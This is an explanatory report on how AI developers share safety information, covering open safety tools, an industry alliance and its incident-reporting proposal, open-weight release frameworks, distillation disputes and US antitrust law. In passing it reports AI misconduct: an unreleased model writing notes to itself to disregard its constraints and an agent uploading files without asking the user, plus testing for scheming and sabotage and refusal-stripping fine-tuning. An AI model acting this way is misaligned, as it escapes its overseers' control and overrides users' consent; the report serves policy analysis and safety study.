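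The list is less useful for the most severe dangers because François and colleagues concentrated on accidental harm and on misuse by people with little skill. They left out highly capable attackers and most work on pretraining. Moonshot could use the list to find a filter for its chat service, but it would learn little about whether an expert could use Kimi for weapons work. Being on such a list also doesn't guarantee that a tool is good. François and colleagues cite research that found faulty or discredited methods in many of the tools catalogued by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

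Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, a community project that develops, maintains and distributes open-source safety tools. Maintenance is probably the most valuable of these activities. A company can publish a filter and then stop working on it, but people keep finding new uses and new attacks, and a small host may have nobody to update its copy. A shared project can update the tool once for everyone who installs it.

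### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched a much larger effort, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the alliance's purpose as building and sharing open technologies, techniques and tools to protect software and AI agents. The statement does not specify what each member must contribute or by when.

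The members include Mistral, Thinking Machines, SpaceXAI and Hugging Face, all outside the FMF. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups, with Amazon joining the alliance on 4 August. The published list of partners does not include Moonshot, Z.AI or DeepSeek. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still absent in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

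The reason for those four absences is unclear. Asked about OpenAI, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies, but he did not say whether OpenAI had applied. A company can stay out of this alliance and still support public sharing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founding sponsors of an older group, the Coalition for Secure AI, which shares open-source security methods and tools, according to Security MEA's *Tech Companies Set up Coalition For Secure AI*.

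#### What members have released

Eight days after the launch, Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* listed contributions from about twenty members. Several of these contributions could help a developer or host of either API-served or open-weight models.

| Tool | Contributor | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Garak | Nvidia | Checks a model for jailbreaks and data leaks before release |
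| RAMPART | Microsoft | Turns red-team findings and real incidents into tests that run whenever the software changes |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Classifies harmful content in several media; has open weights |
| Cedar | Amazon | Sets firm limits on what an AI agent may do |
| ADR | Uber | Reconstructs an agent's activity, from the prompt to the outcome |

Mistral released Shieldstral the same day, but other contributions were older. François and colleagues had listed another of Microsoft's contributions, the red-teaming program PyRIT, more than a year earlier. IBM and Red Hat had launched Lightwell, their project for securing open-source software, in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. When the software company GitLab joined in October, its *Building AI security in the open* (2026) described its contribution as an extension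 of work it was already doing in the open. So far the alliance has collected existing tools at least as much as it has produced new ones.

A good collection would still save a small developer time. However, in about two months of 2026, companies and foundations announced at least five initiatives to secure open-source software, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so developers may again face overlapping tools that don't work together. Most of the alliance's tools protect software and agents, and would do little to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

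At a conference in Prague, Weatherford addressed whether members would share with their rivals. He accepted that companies would ask whether sharing was in their own interest, and pointed to the large number of members. A large membership is weak evidence of sharing, because a company can join by offering a tool it had already published for commercial reasons. Reports of failures would be better evidence, since companies have more reason to withhold them.

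#### SAFE, a proposal for sharing incidents

The alliance has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for sharing such reports. Staff from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would alert the organisations affected, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish guidance, which could include reusable tests and detection rules. The process would be the same for open and proprietary systems. SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports so that the whole industry can learn from them.

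Participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps with AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft also sets deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers.

A deadline helps only after a company recognises that something serious has happened, which took OpenAI weeks in the Hugging Face case. The duty to report near misses might have helped more, because an outside analyst could have asked in June why the agents had a message board. But OpenAI would have had to participate, and it has not joined the alliance. SAFE is also still a request for comments, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*.

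### Whether openness favours defenders

Many of the same companies had signed an open letter three days before the alliance's launch. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the text and lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August. Five of the FMF's six members signed, all except Anthropic. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that supporting the letter is less demanding than joining the alliance. Signatories only oppose broad restrictions on open weights, while alliance members are expected to contribute research, code or models.

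The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders still need open models, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks. When the weights are public, many teams can look for flaws and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. Closed models can also fail or be breached in ways that outsiders can't see, and reliance on a few of them would create single points of failure. The signatories ask governments to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

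Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that they widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Amodei's main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against the virus would take years even in the best case. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says these tests should settle whether open models pose more risk. He says the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

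The signatories are more cautious than Amodei's summary suggests. They write that safety "may" depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. But their security argument is almost entirely about computers, and they do not answer his point about biology. Although an open model can help a company find and repair a software flaw within hours, it cannot vaccinate a population.

Even in cybersecurity, finding more flaws helps defenders only if someone can repair them. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Giving more people a capable model could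 add to this backlog, but it could also help clear it if they used the model to write and check repairs.

Amodei is right that the question needs evidence, but tests before release can supply only part of it. They can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how fast hospitals will install patches or how long a vaccine will take. Both sides also have a commercial interest in the answer, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software to people who run open ones.

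### Thinking Machines' "safe path"

On 31 July, after publishing Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines gave a more detailed account of how to release an open-weight model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that a decision to release weights should depend both on the model and on how well prepared the outside world is for it.

The company's own evaluations of both models had covered weapons and cyberattacks, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests paired with similar-looking harmless ones, across 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations then had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

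Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyber tests. These versions did about as well as existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

That conclusion concerns marginal risk, so it is only as reliable as other developers' tests. Thinking Machines published no scores with its account, which describes only removing refusals, not the extra biology and cyber training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. An expert with specialist data might therefore elicit more capability from Inkling than these tests found.

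For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access gradually:

- A limited group, including people who defend computer systems, uses the model through an API and repairs the weaknesses it finds.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the company's servers to build protective tools, and vetted researchers examine its internal workings.
- The public gets monitored access, so that the company can see how people try to misuse the model.
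- The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

The order of the stages can vary, and a model might never reach the last one. Fine-tuning on the company's servers carries more risk than ordinary API access, but the company can still monitor use and revoke access.

Thinking Machines does not say that Inkling went through these stages. It also does not specify what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, what should stop a release, or how to measure whether the outside world is ready. The company plans to publish access criteria and stop conditions later, and until it does, outsiders can't check whether it has followed its plan.

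The document shows that published knowledge can pass between the two kinds of developer. Thinking Machines says it drew on OpenAI's published method for adversarial fine-tuning, and on data-filtering research by Anthropic, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Its plan to give defenders early access follows Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations. It needed no private agreement to use these ideas.

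### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It adapts a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. Many procedures in the general framework assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. Tse and colleagues go through the stages of risk management, identify where that assumption fails for open weights, and propose substitutes.

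#### Four dimensions of risk

Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment is where and under what controls people run the model. After an open release, this could be anything from a supervised hospital system to a private machine with no safeguards.
- Threat source is who or what could cause harm. A public file is available to every level of attacker at once, and accidents can come from careless fine-tuning as well.
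- Enabling capability is what the model makes possible, which for open weights includes what it can do after modification.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

A release crosses the risk threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. This adds to the case for setting lower capability thresholds for open-weight models, because more attackers can use the same abilities, with fewer controls, once the weights are public.

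A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and society can absorb five successes. An API developer's controls stop 900 of them, leaving 100, so the model stays within the limit if no more than 5% of those 100 succeed. With open weights, the remaining safeguards stop only 100 people. The other 900 would have to succeed less than 0.6% of the time:

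5 / 100 = 5%

5 / 900 ≈ 0.6%

If better defences let society absorb ten successes, both limits double. These numbers are invented. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement rather than a formula, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

Resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. Tse and colleagues say the same model could be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another. But anyone anywhere can download published weights, so a developer that judged resilience by its home country could expose people in places with much weaker defences. Tse and colleagues also suggest open models can increase resilience by helping defenders. That could justify a higher threshold, but only if defences improve faster than attackers gain from the same release. A developer keen to publish has an incentive to assume they will.

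The framework leaves out loss-of-control risks, such as a model evading its operators, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. Thinking Machines' decision to have Inkling tested for these risks seems wiser. The Hugging Face break-in involved closed models, but it showed how much depends on the containment around an agent. An open-weight developer can't choose the containment for downloaded copies.

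#### Three zones

The risk assessment places a model in one of three zones, which determine how the developer may release it.

| Zone | General framework | Open-weight version |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights, provided the risk would stay acceptable after people modified the model |
| Yellow | Deploy with stronger safeguards and authorisation | Limit access or release in stages, for example by API while testing continues |
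| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release; if the weights are already public, rely on measures by hosts and others |

The yellow zone changes most. In the general framework, a developer manages this level of risk with identity checks, API filters and oversight of how customers deploy the model. It would lose all three by publishing the weights, so a yellow-zone model may remain API-served for some time. Waiting does not make the model less capable, so to justify moving it to the green zone, the developer would need to change the model, find that the first assessment was too cautious, or show that defences had improved.

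In their framework, Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or release method. API developers could adopt this rule. Without it, a developer could rely on an old result for a model that has since gained web access or the ability to work as an agent.

#### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the framework's main practical example. Citing dual-use risks, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely, including through its API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

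This is useful evidence that a leading open-weight developer can delay publication and still release a competitive model. However, Tse and colleagues rely on a statement by Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, and do not report what the partners found or what result would have stopped the release. GLM-5.3 also came out three months before the framework, so its release is not evidence of how well the framework's four dimensions and three zones work.

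### Practice and recommendation

Much of the guidance in the two documents has yet to be tried in a release.

| Measure | What developers report doing | What remains a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case tests | Thinking Machines trained Inkling to comply with harmful requests | Tests of many other changes, such as merging models or editing their weights |
| Outside testing | Four organisations tested Inkling; security partners tested GLM-5.3 | Audits with full access to a model's weights and internal workings |
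| Staged release | Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 | Published conditions for moving on or stopping |
| Risk thresholds | Thinking Machines compared Inkling with existing open-weight models | Lower capability thresholds, which Tse and colleagues do not express as scores |
| Shared warnings | No example in either document | Early-warning and incident-response systems across companies |

The row on shared warnings is the least developed, even though an open-weight developer depends on other companies once its model is public. Tse and colleagues mention shared warning systems as one way to make up for the lack of direct monitoring, but do not say who would run them.

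### Public and private sharing compared

Published safety information reaches far more organizations than information shared privately. Moonshot can read OpenAI's method for worst-case tests, and a small host can install Shieldstral, although neither has access to the FMF's private exchange. But recipients also need the skill and computing power to use what is published.

Private sharing should be faster than publication, because a company can send a warning before it has finished investigating or removed sensitive details. However, the FMF has published no figures on how quickly its members share warnings. Publication is often slow, as with Anthropic's threat reports, and Thinking Machines published its account only after releasing Inkling. SAFE's proposed deadlines would lead to quick private warnings and slower public guidance if companies met them.

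Some companies have disclosed failures publicly, although people usually expect them to be more candid in private, where an admission is less likely to cause embarrassment or a lawsuit. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of worrying behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. OpenAI has a new system for investigating and disclosing such cases, and it still decides which ones to make public. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, welcomed the system but noted that it remained internal and voluntary.

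Publishing a claim lets outsiders test it, as Qi and colleagues did with two tamper-resistant defences. When FMF members exchange a safeguard in private, only they can test it, and a member may hesitate to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs.

The clearest reason to keep some information private, such as working jailbreaks and realistic biology tests, is that it could cause harm. Filters, harmless test questions and general methods carry less risk, and many more developers can use them. A company that privately warns others about a jailbreak could therefore also publish a test for the same weakness, without including a working attack.

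## Distillation, rivalry and competition law

Developers that publish safety tests and guidance cannot choose who reads them, and some readers are competitors they accuse of distilling their models without permission. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model (the teacher), collects the answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers or write practice tasks for it. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

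### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on US developers' work and had found new ways around OpenAI's defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). According to extracts in The News, accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through outside services that hid where the requests came from, and employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically.

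Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
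| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, and a busy customer could plausibly send that many. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and matching timing. It attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

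These figures count requests and do not measure how much ability the student models gained. US developers had not yet shown how much Chinese progress depended on distillation, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, an April Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to help them detect distillation and identify who was behind it. People familiar with the exchange said uncertainty about competition law limited what the companies shared.

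In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made similar accusations, alleging "industrial-scale" campaigns, mainly from China. He argued that abilities gained this way might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

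On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

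Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, and the US agencies also recognise it as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But Anthropic objects to the use of fraudulent accounts, which broke its terms of service and regional access restrictions. The agencies conclude from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, according to CyberScoop.

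The dispute already affects safety work. Anthropic treats a very large number of repetitive prompts aimed at a few abilities as a sign of distillation. An outside red team may send similar prompts and also ask the model to explain its reasoning. Anthropic has tightened its checks on security research accounts because they were among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It could not easily tell a Moonshot employee testing Claude for jailbreaks from a distiller.

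### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic says that models built through unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, but it cites no test of a distilled model. According to ASIS International, Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols. Removing them would be a choice by the distilled model's developer, not an effect of distillation itself.

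A student model trained on Claude's answers cannot learn Claude's filters, account checks or monitoring, because these run on servers. It can learn refusals only if its training data contain them. A developer that asks Claude mostly about coding will collect few refusals of weapons requests, so its model will probably answer such requests unless the developer adds its own safety training.

Developers can also use distillation to pass on safeguards. Beam's developers used a model trained on safety data as one of the teachers for their final model. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek collected Claude's inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. The same technique could teach a model to avoid helping with a virus.

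GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's test, which fits Anthropic's claim, since Z.AI is on the agencies' list. But Z.AI may simply have done little refusal training for those tasks. OpenAI had full access to its own models and methods when it built gpt-oss, yet gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks in OpenAI's study either. The *TamperBench* tests showed that refusals offer little protection once weights are public.

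For a proper test, researchers would train one copy of a model on a competitor's answers and another copy on comparable material from elsewhere, give both the same safety training, and compare their abilities and refusals. Anthropic or OpenAI could do this with its own models. If distillation did weaken refusals, open-weight developers could also use the results to estimate how much safety training they need to add.

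The more serious danger may be that distillation gives open-weight models dangerous abilities sooner. Defenders would then have less time to prepare, whether or not the models refuse harmful requests from ordinary users.

### Protecting the public and protecting revenue

US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs US developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to Hindustan Times. These developers therefore have strong commercial reasons to call such distillation a safety problem, though it may also be one.

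One way to separate the two interests is to ask whether the harm would remain if no company lost a customer. A jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons would be just as dangerous. Copying Claude's skill at cyberattacks would still concern the public, but copying its ability to write office software would matter much less. Information about networks of fraudulent accounts serves both interests, because criminals could use these networks too. Anthropic found one that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

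Companies could therefore keep their methods of detecting distillation among themselves and still send warnings about severe misuse to the developers they accuse. A dangerous flaw in Kimi would threaten the same people whether or not Moonshot copied Claude. If Kimi did learn some of its behaviour from Claude, it might also be more likely to share Claude's flaws, which would strengthen the case for warning Moonshot.

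### Why each developer waits

Rivalry discourages disclosure even when nobody has copied anything. Suppose developers A and B have each found a flaw that probably affects both their models. Each time one of them discloses a flaw, the discloser loses 3 points, for staff time, embarrassment and help to a competitor. Both companies gain 2 points, because a disaster involving either model would hurt both. If both disclose, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 point.

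| Points for A, then B | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A stays silent | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gets 1 point more by staying silent, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both stay silent and get nothing, although each would have gained 1 point if both had disclosed.

Reciprocity can change this if the companies expect to keep exchanging findings. Suppose B will stop sharing for good once A withholds something. A can then take 2 points once by staying silent, or earn 1 point in every exchange. If p is the chance that another exchange will follow each one, the expected number of exchanges is 1 / (1 − p), and sharing pays at least as well when:

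1 / (1 − p) ≥ 2, so p ≥ 1/2

This works only if B can tell that A has withheld something, which is hard when nobody outside A knows what its testers found.

A neutral intermediary could hold both reports and release them only when both have arrived, so neither company would risk disclosing alone. It could also remove names and commercial details, so each company would lose less by disclosing. If that loss fell from 3 points to 1, A would gain a point overall by disclosing even if B stayed silent.

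Reciprocity is weaker when companies release their models in different ways. Suppose A serves its model by API and B publishes weights. A can download B's model and find many of its flaws without B's help, so B's report is worth only half a point to A. If both disclose and each loses the original 3 points by doing so, A gets 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5. A would rather have no exchange, so B can't get A to share by threatening to stop sharing. B still gains a point if A's report arrives before B publishes its weights, but the report is worth less to B after that.

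If an intermediary cut A's loss from disclosure to 1, A would get 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 from the same exchange. Judging by these invented numbers, reducing that loss may do more than a promise of equal exchange to encourage sharing between API and open-weight developers. B could also offer something that A cannot download, such as access to the model before its release or reports of misuse from hosts.

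### What US competition law allows

An intermediary could also keep sensitive business information out of an exchange, which matters under US competition (antitrust) law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually apply one of two standards. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are normally illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without examining their actual effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

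Agreeing to delay a release carries more risk under competition law than exchanging safety findings. If Anthropic tells Meta about a jailbreak, each company can still decide for itself what to do, and the two can still compete on price, quality and speed. But if they agree to hold back their next models until they have fixed the jailbreak, customers have less choice for a while, and a court might treat the agreement as a restriction on output.

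| What competitors do | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreaks, incident reports or test methods | Low if they leave out business plans |
| Build a shared safety test | Usually low; courts would probably apply the rule of reason |
| Exchange planned release dates or prices | High, because it could help them coordinate without a formal agreement |
| Delay a release after each decides independently | Low, because there is no agreement |
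| Agree to delay releases | High; a court might find it illegal per se |
| Delay a release because a law requires it | None under antitrust law |

Safety information is harder to separate from commercially sensitive information when it reveals business plans. A detailed report on a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may show competitors how advanced the model is and when it will be ready. An embargo on publishing a jailbreak restricts information, but it comes closer to an agreement to limit output if the companies also promise not to release any affected model until the embargo ends.

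Felstead discusses a scheme in which each developer signs its own contract with the same independent auditor. If one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the auditor tells the other developers, and they pause similar work. The developers would have no direct contract with each other, but one developer's failure would still restrict the others' output. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers at least an argument for the more lenient standard.

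A joint promise not to publish weights above a certain capability level could raise the same problem. It might be justified on safety grounds, but it would also remove a free or cheap alternative to API access. Courts would have good reason to look closely if companies that sell such access proposed it.

#### Why companies remain cautious

Felstead thinks most safety collaboration, such as red-teaming each other's models and sharing incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. The possibility of a challenge can still discourage it. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let technical researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly about security. The problem may be worse for start-ups, which have less money for legal reviews.

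The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. The Act could cover jointly designed red-teaming methods or shared benchmarks, but it excludes many agreements about how companies market or distribute products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the protection partial for companies that want to coordinate a slowdown.

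General guidance is also missing. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on possible replacements in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Even the old guidelines would have offered frontier developers limited reassurance. One of their "safety zones" covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered research where at least three independent efforts could substitute for the joint one.

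### The argument over a waiver

The legal question became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed common federal requirements but said companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, Claims Journal reports.

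Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worried that the two together would protect established companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to discussion and offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

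Part of the disagreement comes from treating different requests as the same. A waiver for conversations about jailbreaks would be much narrower than permission to coordinate a slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson's objection is strongest against that kind of request.

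#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow their progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The Los Angeles Times reports that they point mainly to the public support that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave Amodei's proposal on 12 September. They also cite a July statement by senior employees about competitive pressure against slowing down alone, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit*.

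The subscribers complain that the companies chose together to slow their work for safety. They do not object to a company doing so on its own, so the central question in the case is whether the companies made an agreement or decided independently. Public statements of support on the same day may be weak evidence of an agreement, because companies can react to the same proposal without promising each other anything.

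The subscribers' lawsuit does not challenge the exchange of jailbreaks or test results, but it gives company lawyers another reason for caution because it shows that private plaintiffs can sue even when officials seem tolerant. New guidance from the Justice Department could influence a court, but it would not stop such lawsuits.

#### What competition experts recommended

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would respond to a proposed arrangement. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

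Another expert raised the harder legal problem that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably rules out weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, companies that agreed to delay a release could not defend themselves by showing that the delay had made people safer. The problem matters less for exchanging safety findings, because a well-designed exchange should not harm competition.

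The experts answered a question about slowing releases, so their opposition to an exemption is weak evidence against a narrower law that protects only the exchange of safety information. Requesting a business review letter would be a sensible first step. FMF members and an open-weight developer such as Mistral could describe what they would share, who would see it and how they would leave out release plans. They would get an answer about that specific arrangement without waiting for Congress.

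### The 2015 Act as a model

Companies already have explicit legal protection for sharing some information about cyberattacks. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies share signs of a cyber threat, share defensive measures and help each other investigate without violating antitrust law, as long as they do so for cybersecurity purposes.

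As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It was first due to expire on 30 September 2025. It has since lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed an annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul wants any long-term renewal to include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

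These short extensions make the Act an unreliable basis for a permanent exchange. Industry associations told House leaders in a July letter that Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, depends on the Act's protections. A company that joins such a scheme must plan for the possibility that those protections will lapse within weeks.

The Act would probably cover some of the exchanges that could have helped in the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had warned Hugging Face in May about agents using exposed access tokens, it would have been sharing information about a threat to a computer system. Information about a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a virus fits the Act much less well, because the danger is not to a computer. Unlike the FMF agreement, the Act's exemption does not require membership in a group, so hosts and download sites can use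 it too.

#### Extending the model to AI

Two proposals would extend similar protection to AI risks. The Law Reform Institute drafted an exemption in 2025 for sharing information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". Felstead supports it because companies may need to share information about severe risks as quickly as they do about cyberattacks.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a different bill in July 2026. The risks it covers include help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and theft or distillation of models by countries such as China (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing,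 boycotts and market allocation would stay illegal (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*, 2026).

The bill would help a US API developer warn a US open-weight developer about weapons risks, but it would give the same protection to efforts against distillation, which serve the companies' revenue much more directly. Banks presented the bill as a way for US companies to defend themselves against China and keep their competitive edge (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). A separate provision for warnings about severe harm would be easier to justify as a public safety measure, and companies could use it without first deciding whether the recipient was a commercial threat.

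Claims Journal reports that a person familiar with the bill told Bloomberg in September that Congress had added it to the annual defence bill, but its chances of passing before the end of the year looked slim. The future of both the 2015 Act and its proposed extension to AI may therefore depend on the same defence bill.

### Between US and Chinese developers

Under US antitrust law, telling Moonshot about a jailbreak is no riskier for Anthropic than telling Meta. The greater barriers are political and commercial. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Moonshot cannot openly test Claude as an ordinary customer. The September advisory also makes informal contact harder, because a US developer that sent detailed security findings to one of the six companies might have to explain this to the US government.

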